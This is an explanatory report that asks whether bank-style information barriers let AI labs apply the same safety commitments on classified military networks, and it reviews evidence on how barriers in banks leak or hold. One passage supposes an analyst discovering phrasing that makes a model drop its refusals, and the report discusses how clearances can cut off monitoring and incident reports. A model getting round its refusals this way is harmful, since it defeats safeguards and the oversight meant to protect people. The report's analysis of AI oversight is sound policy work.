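# Do Internal Divisions Let AI Labs Keep Consistent Safety Commitments?

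## What is an internal barrier, and what would it have to do in an AI lab?

OpenAI publishes one set of rules for everyone who uses its models. In February 2026 it also agreed to run its models on the US military's classified computer networks. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense, OpenAI promised to keep safety researchers "in the loop" if they are cleared, meaning that the government has vetted them and allowed them to see secrets. OpenAI's rules should apply on the classified networks too, but its safety staff who lack a clearance, presumably most of them, have no access to those networks.

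Its competitors are in a similar position. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began classified work earlier. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put models on US classified networks and the first to supply custom models to national security customers. Anthropic and the Pentagon then disagreed over limits on use. An official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that by September 2026 about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved from Anthropic to other vendors. Military users were trying newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on Maven, a Palantir software system. The Pentagon also uses commercial models on an unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, so the same company can supply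 it with models for both classified and unclassified work.

AI companies are new to this kind of division, but banks, accountants and law firms have used it for decades to contain conflicts of interest, and rules and case law have developed on how to do it. Whether their experience helps an AI company keep the same safety promises on both sides of a division depends first on what the barriers are for.

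### What a barrier consists of

An information barrier is a set of rules, physical separations and monitoring that stops information passing between parts of one firm. In *China Walls*, Lee, Nathan and Wang (2024) list "firewall", "ethical screen" and "insulation wall" as other names for it, and trace the most common name, "Chinese wall", to the Great Wall of China.

Large banks need internal barriers because they owe different clients duties that they cannot all honour. Lee and colleagues give the example of a group that owns both a dealer, which trades with clients, and a mutual fund. When a hedge fund brings the dealer a very large order, the group owes the mutual fund's investors the benefit of what it knows, but it also owes the hedge fund secrecy. If a barrier stops the dealer from talking to the mutual fund, the law treats the two as separate entities, and the dealer no longer owes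 the fund's investors anything. Tuch (2014), in *Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers*, calls the barrier the primary regulatory response to such incompatible duties. A barrier in effect lets one firm count as two, which matters a good deal for an AI company that has promised to act as a single firm.

The usual parts, drawing mostly on the list in Lee and colleagues, are these:

- Separate premises. Each unit has its own offices, lifts and entrances, with opaque and soundproof partitions where two units share a floor.
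- Access rights. Staff can open only the files and rooms that belong to their own side.
- Recorded communications. The firm keeps its employees' business emails and messages, and reviews those that contain sensitive information.
- Restrictions on people. Employees who move from one side to the other sit out a cooling-off period, and watch lists name the securities that staff may not trade or advise on.
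- Officers who enforce the barrier, with a plan for what to do when something leaks.

Somebody has to run the whole firm, so some people, such as senior managers and risk managers, are allowed to see what happens on both sides of the barrier. They are described as "above the wall", and banks apply extra rules to them. The firm records every occasion on which such an executive receives confidential information, and the executive must then withdraw from any business related to it. The SEC (2012), the US securities regulator, published a staff report on how brokers handle confidential information. According to Financial Planning's *Broker-Dealers' Private Information Not Private Enough*, SEC examiners warned that undocumented disclosures to people above the wall could lead to breaches of securities law.

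### Two kinds of conflict

A firm has an information conflict when one part of it knows something that another part could misuse. It has an incentive conflict when it gains from a biased judgement, regardless of who knows what. An English case from 1998 contains a clear example of each.

The accountancy firm KPMG spent 18 months helping Prince Jefri Bolkiah, a brother of the Sultan of Brunei, with a large lawsuit. According to the House of Lords judgment in *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), some 168 KPMG people worked on assignments for the prince between 1996 and 1998, and the firm learnt what he owned, where it was and which companies held it. In July 1998, KPMG took on a job for the Brunei Investment Agency, which the prince used to chair. The agency wanted to trace money that had left its funds, and the trail might well lead to him. This was an information conflict because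 one group of accountants already knew where the prince's wealth was, and another group in the same department was about to look for it.

KPMG responded by setting up a barrier. It staffed the new project with people who confirmed that they held no confidential information about the prince. In London, they worked in a restricted room in a different building, on separate file servers, and KPMG deleted the electronic records of the earlier job from its own machines. The firm's solicitors interviewed everyone on the new team. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still stopped the work. Lord Millett, who gave the main judgment, contrasted the financial industry's established arrangements, which separate whole departments, with KPMG's, which were "established ad hoc" and "erected within a single department", according to CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese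 Walls* (1999). Accountancy Age's *Big Five* (1999) reported that he wanted a barrier to be part of a firm's organisational structure, with physical separation and compliance officers monitoring it.

The incentive conflict came earlier, on 3 July, when three KPMG partners met the firm's solicitors to decide whether it could properly accept the agency's instructions. They concluded that there was no conflict of interest, because the prince had stopped being a client two months before. But KPMG stood to earn fees if it accepted, and one of the three partners went on to lead the project. Trapp's *Tearing down the walls* reports that the judge who first heard the case spoke of a conflict "between a former client and an accountant's interest in getting more work". No partition between the two teams could have removed that interest, because the partners would still have had a reason to accept even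 if every accountant on the new project had known nothing about the prince's affairs.

Regulators tend to address incentive conflicts with other tools. For example, a bank that holds insured deposits has a motive to prop up its sister companies by dealing with them on favorable terms. The US rule against this restricts the bank's transactions but not what its staff may know. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the rule caps a bank's outstanding transactions at 20% of its capital for all affiliates combined and 10% for any one affiliate, and requires market prices.

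An AI company with defence customers holds secrets on one side of its business that must not reach the other, and it earns money when it interprets its own safety rules loosely.

### What an AI company has promised

A safety commitment is an AI company's public promise about how it will test, restrict, monitor or withhold its models. Companies make these promises in several documents, which apply to different things.

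The usage policy is the company's set of rules on what customers may do with its models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version in force since 20 November, forbids using the company's services to develop, buy or use weapons, or to identify people by their biometrics in public spaces in real time. It also forbids national security, intelligence and law enforcement work that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved. According to the changelog, OpenAI recast the document in October 2025 as "a universal set of policies" for all its products. OpenAI reserves the right to grant exceptions to specific partners case by case, and each exception applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions. The document does not commit OpenAI to publishing the exceptions. An outsider can therefore read the general rules and know that exceptions are possible, but cannot tell which customers have them.

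A safety framework applies to the model, regardless of who the customer is. The company tests a new model against preset thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and must have stronger safeguards in place if the model crosses one. Safeguards are the technical limits around a model: training it to refuse certain requests, filters, monitoring, and classifiers (programs that scan requests and answers for misuse). OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

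Frameworks also change. A month earlier, OpenAI had already begun rewriting this one, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That complicates any promise to apply a framework uniformly, since a government unit (the staff, network or product line through which a company serves government customers separately) has to keep up with each new edition.

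Red lines rule out particular uses whoever the customer is. In its February statement, OpenAI named mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The company's later Principles for National Security Partnerships, which it folded into the usage policy in October, keep the red line on surveillance but change the one on weapons. Under the principles, OpenAI declines to support systems that remove or limit "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force. This is harder to check than a flat ban on directing weapons, because an inspector needs to see how people used the system as well as what it is connected to.

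### Classified networks and clearances

A classified network is a government-controlled computer network for secret information, closed to people without clearance. A clearance is the government's finding, after an investigation, that a person is eligible to see secrets up to a certain level. Clearance is necessary but often not enough. According to OpenAI's advertisement for a *Personnel Security Specialist* on its industrial security team, employees also need access to the particular programme, briefings, and the government customer's approval. Some customers require a polygraph test, and the team debriefs employees when they leave a programme. A safety researcher with a top-level clearance may therefore still have no right to look at a given deployment.

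On paper, much of this resembles a bank's barrier, with its separate rooms, access lists, records and security officers, but two differences make it harder for the company. First, a bank chooses which of its managers sit above the wall, supervised by a regulator, whereas on a classified network the choice belongs to the government, which is also the customer whose use of the model the company has promised to limit. Second, the barrier restricts information in only one direction, because cleared staff can bring in everything their uncleared colleagues know but may not take out what they learn inside.

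### What has to stay the same, and what has to cross

The two sides of such a division could differ in three ways. The written policy could differ, through an exception, a separate contract or a separate set of terms for government customers. Oversight could differ in who monitors how people use the model, what records they keep, and who hears when something goes wrong. The model's behavior could also differ, either because the company has trained, configured or filtered a government version differently, or because the same model receives requests there that it never receives elsewhere.

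A company can apply the same policy to military customers without 
providing the same oversight or the same model. It could apply the policy word for word on a classified network where nobody is in a position to notice a breach. It could also keep excellent logs of a model that follows looser rules. A claim that a company holds "the same standards" for military customers therefore needs separate evidence for the policy, the oversight and the model.

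Of the three, the written policy is the easiest to copy across, since a document can be moved into a classified network. Oversight and behaviour depend on information coming back out, which makes the comparison with banks harder to sustain. Suppose an analyst on a classified network discovers that phrasing requests a certain way makes the model drop its refusals. On an ordinary commercial service, a classifier may flag the exchange. A safety researcher then reads the log, the company retrains the model or adjusts a filter, and every customer gets the repair. On the classified network, the government controls the machine that holds the log. The request may itself be secret, because it names a target or shows what an agency is interested in. A cleared engineer might understand the flaw but have no right to describe it to the colleague who could fix it.

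OpenAI accepts in its principles that in highly sensitive settings "our visibility may appropriately be limited". It wants government officials with the right authority and access to oversee high-risk deployments, supplemented by audit logs and misuse classifiers where the risk warrants it. It also promises to share what it learns from these partnerships with the rest of the company, "consistent with legal and security obligations". The value of that promise depends on how much those obligations allow it to share. Anthropic has gone further, and told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

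A bank's barrier succeeds when it keeps information from crossing, but a uniform safety standard fails unless incident reports, test results, and data on how people use the model can cross. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 account of its own methods, includes monitoring, incident response and disclosure, each of which consists of somebody telling somebody else what happened. The difference is clearest for the people above the wall. A bank executive who learns something from the far side must withdraw from the matter, whereas a head of safety who learns that a model has misbehaved there must do something about it.

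Proof that barriers work in banks would suggest that a large firm can control what passes between its parts, which would reassure a government customer. It would also suggest that a well-built barrier could stop incident reports along with secrets. An AI lab needs a barrier that holds back operational secrets but lets safety findings through. Banks did not design theirs to do that, so each part of the analogy with banks and law firms has to be tested.

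## Did barriers in banks stop leaks when firms policed themselves?

American banks began to set up internal barriers in the 1960s, under pressure from securities law. A bank's commercial department lends to companies and learns confidential information about them, while its trust department invests money for families and pension plans. Banks used to advertise how much the commercial department helped the trust department, and courts expected a careful trustee to use whatever the bank knew. In 1961, the SEC began to hold firms liable for trading on inside information, and banks then wrote rules to keep the two departments apart.

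Herman and Safanda (1972), in *The Commercial Bank Trust Department and the "Wall"*, interviewed about 300 people from 65 banks to find out how the rules worked in practice. For 30 of the banks, they learnt whether trust staff could read the commercial department's credit files. Eleven still allowed it, though five of those only indirectly. Another ten had allowed it at some point between 1966 and 1970. Nine had closed the files completely, but for seven of them the only evidence was a senior officer's account of the official policy.

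Employees mostly decided for themselves what counted as confidential and whether they were following the rule. Herman and Safanda found no bank with a permanent system for supervising what passed between the departments. David Rockefeller, the chairman of Chase Manhattan, had told Congress in 1971 that no inside information flowed from the bank's commercial side to its trust investments. Herman and Safanda doubted this, and added that no officer in Rockefeller's position could know it.

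Senior managers could also get past the walls. In 1969, Leasco Data Processing threatened to bid for Chemical Bank. Chemical had an official wall, but its management quickly got a detailed breakdown of the Leasco shares in its trust customers' accounts.

Herman and Safanda also considered the kind of barrier an AI lab would need, which stops some information and lets the rest through. Much of what lenders knew was not inside information, and trust departments could legally use it. In theory, a barrier could block only the inside information, but no bank in the study had procedures for doing this. The study is half a century old and predates compliance staff reviewing employees' emails, so it is weak evidence about what a modern firm could manage. It does suggest that a rule against passing secrets achieves little if nobody checks whether employees follow it.

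### Inferring leaks from trades

Outsiders can't hear a loan officer talk to a trader, and interviews only uncover what people will admit. Enforcement cases reveal only the people who got caught, such as the bank employee whom the SEC (2021) accused of exploiting at least 45 deals. Economists therefore look for signs of leaks in trading records. They pick a secret that one part of a bank probably held, such as a coming merger, and find the date it became public. Then they check whether another part of the bank, or a favoured client, traded the stock in the right direction before that date, and did so more often than comparable investors.

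A bank's well-timed trades may reflect expertise rather than a leak. A bank that lends to carmakers may understand the industry well enough for its traders to do well in car shares without hearing anything from the loan officers. Most of the dispute in this literature is about whether researchers can use the data to distinguish expertise from leaks.

Several studies found signs of leaks or of pressure across the wall. *Chinese Walls in German Banks* (Lehar and Randl, 2006) examines analysts, who publish earnings forecasts. So does research by Chen and Martin, which Martin describes in *Does Information Flow Over the Walls within Large Banking Conglomerates?* *Pre-announcement merger trading by investment bank-affiliated mutual funds* (Mooney, 2020) examines funds that belong to the same group as a merger adviser. *Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023) summarises two more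 studies, by Massa and Rehman (2008) and by Ivashina and Sun (2011), and presents a new one.

| Study | Source of the private information | Who may have used it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehar and Randl | Long-term ties between banks and German companies, 1994–2001 | The banks' own analysts | Forecasts fitted a compromise between the employer's interests and the analysts' careers |
| Massa and Rehman | A bank's loans | Mutual funds in the same group | The funds traded profitably in the bank's borrowers |
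| Chen and Martin | A bank's loans | The bank's own analysts | Errors in annual earnings forecasts fell by 17% relative to benchmark forecasts |
| Ivashina and Sun | Loans that several lenders share | Institutional investors among the lenders | They earned unusually high returns around major changes to the loans |
| Mooney | Advice to takeover targets | Mutual funds in the same group | The funds bought before mergers were announced and were more likely to sell out before mergers collapsed |

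Lehar and Randl's result is better evidence of loyalty than of leaks, since an analyst can favour the bank's clients without knowing any secrets. Chen and Martin's result is harder to explain by loyalty, because the analysts' forecasts became more accurate. But the forecasts may have improved without leaks, since analysts may have more reason to study a company their bank lends to.

In *Confidential Information* (2020), an interview with his university, Jefferson, Mooney reported that he had matched 3,846 mergers against the holdings of 10,803 mutual funds. A bank's funds bought stock in about 22% of the takeover targets that the bank advised, but in only 2% of the targets that it did not. A target's price rises by an average of 20% on the day of the announcement, so these purchases were valuable. Asked if this was a smoking gun, Mooney said he was "hesitant to call it smoking, or even a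 gun", because data on both mergers and fund holdings are noisy and causality is very hard to show.

Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) came to the opposite conclusion in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*. They used trading data from individual brokers, covering 1997 to 2002 according to a library record of the study, to look for clients who profited from an investment bank's work on takeovers, share issues or loans. They found little evidence of this after trying several approaches, and little in the banks' own market making, the trades a bank makes to supply buyers and sellers with stock.

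They argued that their finer data cast doubt on earlier findings, which typically relied on US institutions' quarterly reports of their holdings. Suppose a fund reports no shares in a company at the end of December and 50,000 at the end of March, and a takeover bid for the company became public in mid-February. The fund may have bought in January on a tip, or in March after reading the news. The quarterly reports would be the same in both cases, so a researcher who assumes that funds bought before the news will count some later trades as leaks.

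This is a good objection, but it isn't decisive. *Institutional Trading around M&A Announcements* (2019) contrasts Griffin and colleagues' findings with those of a 2010 study by Jegadeesh and Tang. That study looked at much the same group, institutions whose main broker was also advising the takeover target, and found that they bought before the announcement and made significant profits. Griffin and colleagues also kept their conclusion narrow. They wrote that institutions seem reluctant to use inside information "in traceable manners", which leaves open the possibility that they use it in less traceable ways.

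One such route is through other banks. In *Strategic Communication among Banks*, Bittner, Fecht and colleagues (2024) used supervisory data on international banks and found that those with close ties to the target's adviser traded profitably in the target's stock before the deal became public. Close ties to the buyer's adviser brought no such advantage. When banks tied to the target's adviser traded this way, the buyer paid a higher premium, which benefits the target's shareholders, whom that adviser represents. A study that checked only for share purchases by the adviser's own traders would have missed this trading.

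### What German banks did with their borrowers' secrets

Haselmann and colleagues avoided the problem of coarse data because German supervisors let them see individual trades. The July 2026 version of their study, retitled *Conflicts of Interest in Banks*, concerns proprietary trading, in which a bank buys and sells securities for its own profit. The US Volcker Rule bans this for banks with insured deposits. In Europe, an expert group proposed a similar ban, but the EU settled for internal barriers. Avci, Schipani and Seyhun write in *Eliminating Conflicts of Interests in Banks* that eighty-five years of public policy on conflicts in banks have had only limited success.

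EU law forbids trading on inside information. But Article 9 of the Market Abuse Regulation lets a bank trade a borrower's shares while its loan officers hold inside information about that borrower, as long as the bank has adequate and effective arrangements to keep the information from its traders. Whether the trade is legal therefore depends on a barrier that the bank itself builds and runs. Tuch (2014), in *Financial Conglomerates and Chinese Walls*, points out that these barriers keep their legal effect even though studies have found that they fail in important contexts.

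BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, collected every trade by institutions with a German banking licence. The Bundesbank, the central bank, kept a register of these institutions' loans above €1.5 million, and above €1 million from 2015. Because the two sets of records belonged to different agencies, nobody had combined them for supervision. BaFin brought insider trading cases during these years, but its trade records alone did not show whether a bank was trading the stock of a company it lent to.

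The combined data cover 47 banks and 618 listed companies from 2012 to 2017. They contain about 168 million trades, worth €3.5 trillion, and 39,994 corporate events such as earnings reports, profit warnings and takeovers. The study counts a bank as a company's "relationship bank" if it is the company's largest lender or provides at least 25% of its loans. Of the banks, 28 met this definition for at least one company.

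For each bank and event, Haselmann and colleagues calculated the bank's net purchases in the two weeks before the news: shares bought minus shares sold, as a fraction of all the company's shares. Their main model is

Net purchases = β₁ × Relationship + β₂ × Relationship × Good news + event effect + bank-and-industry effect + error

With the event effect, the model compares banks trading the same stock ahead of the same news. With the bank-and-industry effect, it also compares each bank's trades in its borrowers with its trades in other companies in the same industry. The coefficient β₂ measures how much larger the gap between purchases before good news and purchases before bad news was for lending banks than for other banks. It should be close to zero if nothing leaks and lenders have no special skill.

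Across all events, β₂ was 0.03 basis points of the company's shares (a basis point is a hundredth of one percent). For unscheduled news about earnings and dividends, it was 0.20. It rose to 0.31 when the news moved the share price by more than 2%, and was not significant for smaller moves. The lenders did best with events that surprised the market, whereas expertise should help most with events that everyone can prepare for, such as a scheduled earnings report.

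These amounts are tiny fractions of a company, so the study also offers a more intuitive test. Haselmann and colleagues call a trade suspicious if the bank trades in the right direction before the news, by buying ahead of good news or selling ahead of bad, and then trades the opposite way in the two weeks afterwards, which would close the position and take the profit. A bank that traded by flipping a coin would have a 50% chance of doing each, and a 25% chance of doing both.

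Across all banks and events, the actual rate was 25.7%, barely above the 25% expected from coin flips. For unscheduled events that moved the price by more than 2%, banks without a lending relationship had a rate of 25.8%. Lending to the company raised the rate by 6.2 percentage points, to about 32%. Because the banks without a relationship came so close to 25%, the result depends little on whether real traders behave like coins. Most "suspicious" trades by lenders were therefore luck. Out of 100 occasions, about 26 would have looked suspicious anyway and the relationship accounts for another six, which is too weak a difference to convict any one trader.

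Haselmann and colleagues calculated trading gains and losses for the 33 banks that reported their holdings from 2014 to 2017, revaluing their positions at market prices every day. A bank made about €400,000 more per quarter in the stock of a company it lent to than in other stocks. Lending banks had an average of 11 such borrowers at a time, so the extra gain was roughly €4.4 million per bank per quarter. In stocks without a lending relationship, the average bank lost between €66,000 and €80,000 a quarter. Comparing a bank's results in the same stock with and without a loan to the company doubles the estimated gain to about €800,000, but that estimate is imprecise and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

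### Expertise or inside knowledge?

The trading advantage could also have come from banks lending to companies they already understood well. Haselmann and colleagues tested this by following the same bank and the same company over time. Expertise should fade slowly after a loan ends, whereas a borrower stops sending its lender confidential reports as soon as there is no loan. The estimated advantage, β₂, was 0.27 while the bank was a main lender and 0.03 after the relationship ended. The second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its margin of error is about plus or minus 0.25, so some of the advantage might have lingered. In the quarter after a large new loan, when the bank had probably received fresh information, the advantage was more than three times as large as in other quarters of the same relationship.

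The cleverest test uses events that involve two companies. Suppose company A plans to take over company B, and a bank lends to A but has no relationship with B. The bank probably knows about the bid, because A needs money to pay for it. If the bank's traders do well trading B's shares before the bid, they may have heard about it from colleagues in lending, or they may just be good at trading B. Their record around B's other events, which have nothing to do with A, shows which explanation is right.

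A bank's lending relationship with A raised the rate of suspicious trades in B's stock by about 20 percentage points before joint events. Before B's other events, the same banks did no better than anyone else. Expertise therefore seems an unlikely explanation, since it would have to appear only when the bank's own borrower was on the other side of the deal. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the joint-event result is based on only 742 observations, compared with more than 75,000 for the other events.

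### Signs of concealment

Information can cross a barrier by accident, for instance if a trader overhears something at lunch. Haselmann and colleagues looked at how the banks carried out the trades to see whether they were knowingly using leaked information. Almost all the insider trading cases that BaFin disclosed between 2012 and 2017 involved news that moved the share price by more than 10%. The lenders' advantage was clear for moves between 2% and 10% but disappeared above 10%.

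Lenders also tended to build their well-timed positions from many small trades instead of a few large ones, even after adjusting for position size. The same bank changed how it traded the same stock when it became, or stopped being, the company's main lender. Traders have an ordinary reason to split up orders, since a large one moves the price against them, but that applies to every stock and doesn't explain why a bank would trade differently when its lending role changed.

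Other traders seem to have noticed. In over-the-counter trades, where each party knows who the other is, lenders got worse prices for their borrowers' shares than on anonymous exchanges. The difference was about one cent per share, or a little over a fifth of the usual gap between buying and selling prices. Before good news, the lenders moved more of their buying to exchanges.

This evidence fits deliberate use of borrowers' secrets better than it fits a few careless conversations, but it doesn't prove intent. The study cannot show who in the bank knew what, and a trader may prefer an exchange just because the price is better. James Barth, an economist at Auburn University, told ProMarket that supervisors may worry less about modest profits of this kind. If so, a bank could stay out of trouble by keeping each gain small.

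### How a trading limit can give away a secret

A secret can also reach the traders without anyone breaking a rule. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted each bank to know its total exposure to every company, including loans and shares. German rules require risk management to cover the whole institution, so risk managers can lawfully see information from both sides of the wall. They are not allowed to tell the traders what the loan officers know, but they set limits on what the traders can hold, and those limits can reveal the secret.

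Suppose that a bank's traders have bet against a company by selling its shares short, so that the bank will lose money if the price rises. The bank also lends to the company, and the leak could then happen like this:

1. The company tells its loan officer that it is about to announce unexpectedly good results.
2. The loan officer updates the company's credit file, and the risk managers see the change.
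3. The risk managers also see the short position, and realise that the bank is about to lose money on it.
4. They lower the traders' limit for that stock, or flag the position as too large, without giving a reason.
5. The traders have to buy back shares. They can also guess that somebody above the wall expects the price to rise.

Everyone in this story did their job. If the risk manager had kept quiet and left the limit alone, the secret would have been protected, but the bank would have taken a loss that risk management exists to prevent.

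Haselmann and colleagues had no data on limits, so they looked at how banks handled positions that would worry a risk manager. Lenders traded most strongly when the coming news would cause them a loss. Before large, unscheduled good news, lenders with a short position bought 0.81 basis points more of the company's shares than non-lenders with a short position. The difference was only 0.16 for banks that already owned the stock and 0.04 for those with no position. Before bad news, lenders that owned the stock sold it, while those with short positions or none did nothing unusual.

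Intervention by risk managers would produce this pattern, but the study acknowledges that a loan officer warning a trader directly would too. Risk limits also don't easily explain why lenders that already owned the shares bought more before good news. A better credit rating might have raised their limit, but it wouldn't have required them to buy. Both risk managers and loan officers may have influenced the trades.

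The trading limit suggests a risk for AI labs, which is that someone who works above the wall may reveal a secret by acting on it. A head of safety with a clearance might learn that a model has failed on a classified network, then tighten a filter on the company's models everywhere. Uncleared engineers would see the new filter and could guess what had gone wrong. A bank would count that as a leak. The lab needs the repair to reach every customer, so it would have to agree with the government in advance on how much such a change may reveal.

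### Moving the traders into a subsidiary

Germany's Bank Separation Act, passed in August 2013, imposed a stronger form of separation. It requires banks with very large trading businesses to move their proprietary trading into a legally, organisationally and financially separate subsidiary. The Act applies to a bank if its trading activities exceed €100 billion, or if they exceed 20% of its total assets and were at least €90 billion in the preceding three years. Banks had until July 2016 to comply.

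Haselmann and colleagues found similar signs of informed trading before and after the Act. This is only weak evidence that a separate legal entity fails to stop leaks. The Act exempts trading connected with a bank's hedging and leaves room for discretion over what counts as proprietary trading, and several legal scholars expected it to have little practical effect. The sample banks traded €636 billion in German shares in 2017, the first full year under the new rules, less than in 2015 but more than in 2012 or 2013. The data also end only eighteen months after the deadline.

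So the German experience cannot show what a complete separation would have done, because the Act kept risk management at the centre of the group. Even a bank that moved all its traders into a subsidiary still had a department that could see both the loans and the trades and set limits for both.

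## Do barriers in banks hold when a regulator enforces them?

The best evidence that an internal barrier can hold comes from trading in the Israeli shekel. Lee and colleagues studied barriers between banks' currency dealers and the investment funds in the same groups, and found no sign that confidential information crossed them. They credit regulators, above all the SEC. Their evidence that the barriers held is strong, but their evidence that regulators were the reason is much weaker.

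### Large trades as a test

A currency dealer learns a lot from its clients' orders. If a big investor starts selling shekels, the exchange rate may move, and a fund that hears about the sales early can profit.

The Bank of Israel records almost every shekel trade, with the names of both parties. The May 2025 version of the study uses about 21 million of these trades from 2019 to 2024, by 46 conglomerates and about 7,700 funds. The banks had little reason to disguise their trades, because Israeli regulators neither require nor enforce barriers within banks. According to the December 2024 draft, dealers traded about $2.8 billion a day with funds, but they traded with funds in their own group only four times in five years, for a total of $5.51.

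Lee and colleagues looked for leaks when a leak would have been most valuable. Traders tend to make larger trades when they have better information, so the researchers picked out each firm's largest trades, defined in the draft as the top 0.1% by value. They found about 17,000 and checked whether other funds suddenly traded more than usual at the same time.

Many funds trade heavily on the same day for innocent reasons, such as a central bank announcement. Lee and colleagues therefore compared the dealer's affiliated funds with unrelated funds, which are outside the group and never trade with the dealer. In simplified form, the draft's model is

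Fund's daily volume = α × Affiliated + fund-and-event effect + calendar-date effect + days-from-event effect + error

"Affiliated" is 1 for a fund in the dealer's group and 0 for an unrelated fund. The model estimates α separately for each of 11 trading days, from five days before the large trade to five days after, and measures it in standard deviations of a fund's own daily volume. If α is close to zero, affiliated funds behaved like unrelated ones.

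The draft uses Goldman Sachs to illustrate the design. Suppose Goldman's dealer makes one of its largest shekel trades on a Tuesday. One fund belongs to Goldman, another belongs to Bank of America and is a regular client of Goldman's dealer, and a third has no connection to the dealer. The figures below are invented to match the study's average results, with one standard deviation of each fund's daily volume set at $5 million.

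| Fund | Extra trading on Tuesday | Extra trading beyond the unrelated fund's | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fund | $1.0 million | – | – |
| Goldman's fund, behind the barrier | $0.9 million | −$0.1 million | −0.02 |
| Bank of America's fund, a client | $10.5 million | $9.5 million | 1.9 |

In the May 2025 version, the average was −0.02 standard deviations for walled-off affiliates (standard error 0.04) and 1.9 for client funds. Lee and colleagues also looked at pairs of funds in the same group, which have no barrier between them. When one fund made an exceptionally large trade, its sister funds' volume rose by 1.7 standard deviations.

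### Why the zero is credible

A result of zero could mean that the method can't detect leaks. This is unlikely, because the method did detect leaks to client funds, and earlier research had already shown that dealers pass information to their regular clients. Lee and colleagues excluded any client that traded with the dealer on the day of the large trade or in the next five days, so the extra volume wasn't the other side of the dealer's own trade.

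Sister funds reacted strongly to each other's large trades when no barrier stood between them. This counts against another possibility, that firms in the same group have no interest in each other's secrets and the barrier therefore has nothing to stop.

Lee and colleagues ran several further checks in the draft:

- Small and medium-sized trades produced no reaction even among clients, which supports the assumption that large trades carry the valuable information.
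- The affiliated funds showed no reaction in calm periods or in crises, and it made no difference whether they were hedge funds or how large they were.
- In the opposite direction, when a fund made the large trade, unaffiliated dealers that regularly traded with it increased their volume by 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers could rule out an increase of more than 0.08 for dealers in the fund's own group.

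The estimates changed between versions. In the December 2024 draft, the increase for client funds was only 0.76 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out only reactions above 0.53 standard deviations by affiliated funds. The later version separates the two groups far more clearly, but the size of the client effect is best treated as a rough estimate.

The result for sister funds may also exaggerate how much a dealer and a fund would share without a barrier. One manager may run several funds and place similar orders for all of them on the same day, so their volumes would rise together even if nobody had passed on a secret. A dealer and a fund are less likely to share a manager. Lee and colleagues tried to exclude common causes by checking whether sister funds began trading more before the event, but orders placed on the same day would pass that check.

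An average near zero is also consistent with occasional leaks. With a standard error of 0.04, the true average could plausibly be as high as 0.06. If each leak raised a fund's volume by 1.9 standard deviations, as for the average client, leaks after about 3% of the large trades would produce that average. The study does rule out the routine sharing that earlier research on banks had led people to expect.

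### Punishing a weak barrier without proving a leak

According to Tuch, barriers fail because market discipline is limited and because it is hard to detect and prove that a bank has used confidential information. A company that tells its bank a secret will rarely find out that the bank's traders used it, so it has no reason to change banks. Lawsuits don't help much either because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the two parties to a breach belong to the same group and won't sue each other.

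A regulator can punish a weak barrier without proving that anyone misused inside information. Section 15(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires brokers to establish, maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent such misuse. An inspector can then check who has access to the order system, without having to show what anyone did with the orders. According to Lee and colleagues, the SEC began in 2018 to punish weak barriers without proof of insider trading.

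In July 2018, the SEC fined Mizuho Securities, the US brokerage of a Japanese bank, $1.25 million (SEC, 2018). One of Mizuho's trading desks handled orders from companies buying back their own shares. Mizuho's rules barred traders on other desks from seeing these orders, but the head trader of its US desk could open them from his workstation. The two desks also shared a floor, so staff could overhear each other.

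Traders on Mizuho's US desk told some hedge funds about the orders, using phrases such as "zero plus" that the industry understood to mean a buyback. In January 2014, for example, they told at least two hedge funds about one company's orders for a million of its own shares on each of four days, which came to between 7.6% and 9.9% of all trading in the stock. They could have found sellers without doing this, because algorithms carried out more than 99.8% of the buyback trades. Mizuho removed the head trader's access in early 2015, shortly after it learnt of the SEC's investigation, and later moved the buyback work to another floor.

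The SEC didn't allege any unlawful trading in this case, which fits Lee and colleagues' account. But the same order cites earlier cases under the same rule, including those against Gabelli in 1994, Morgan Stanley in 2006, Merrill Lynch in 2009, Goldman Sachs in 2012 and Deutsche Bank in 2016. It also cites decisions from 1999 and 2014 for the principle that the SEC doesn't have to prove insider trading. The SEC (2006) fined Morgan Stanley $10 million because it had failed for years to monitor trading in hundreds of thousands of accounts held by employees and people connected to them. So the SEC was punishing weak barriers well before 2018. It may have done so more often afterwards, but a few cited cases aren't enough to establish that.

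Two later cases involve failures after the supposed turning point. According to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025), the broker Virtu Americas agreed to pay $2.5 million over allegations that it failed to keep its own traders out of customers' order data from January 2018 to April 2019. The SEC had also accused Virtu of misleading customers. National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025) quotes the complaint's allegation that Virtu told customers it used "systematic separation between business groups" when "virtually all employees" could see the data. The SEC dropped those claims in the settlement, although they had survived a motion to dismiss. They are the closest parallel in the case to an AI company's public safety commitments, because they concerned what the firm told outsiders about its barrier.

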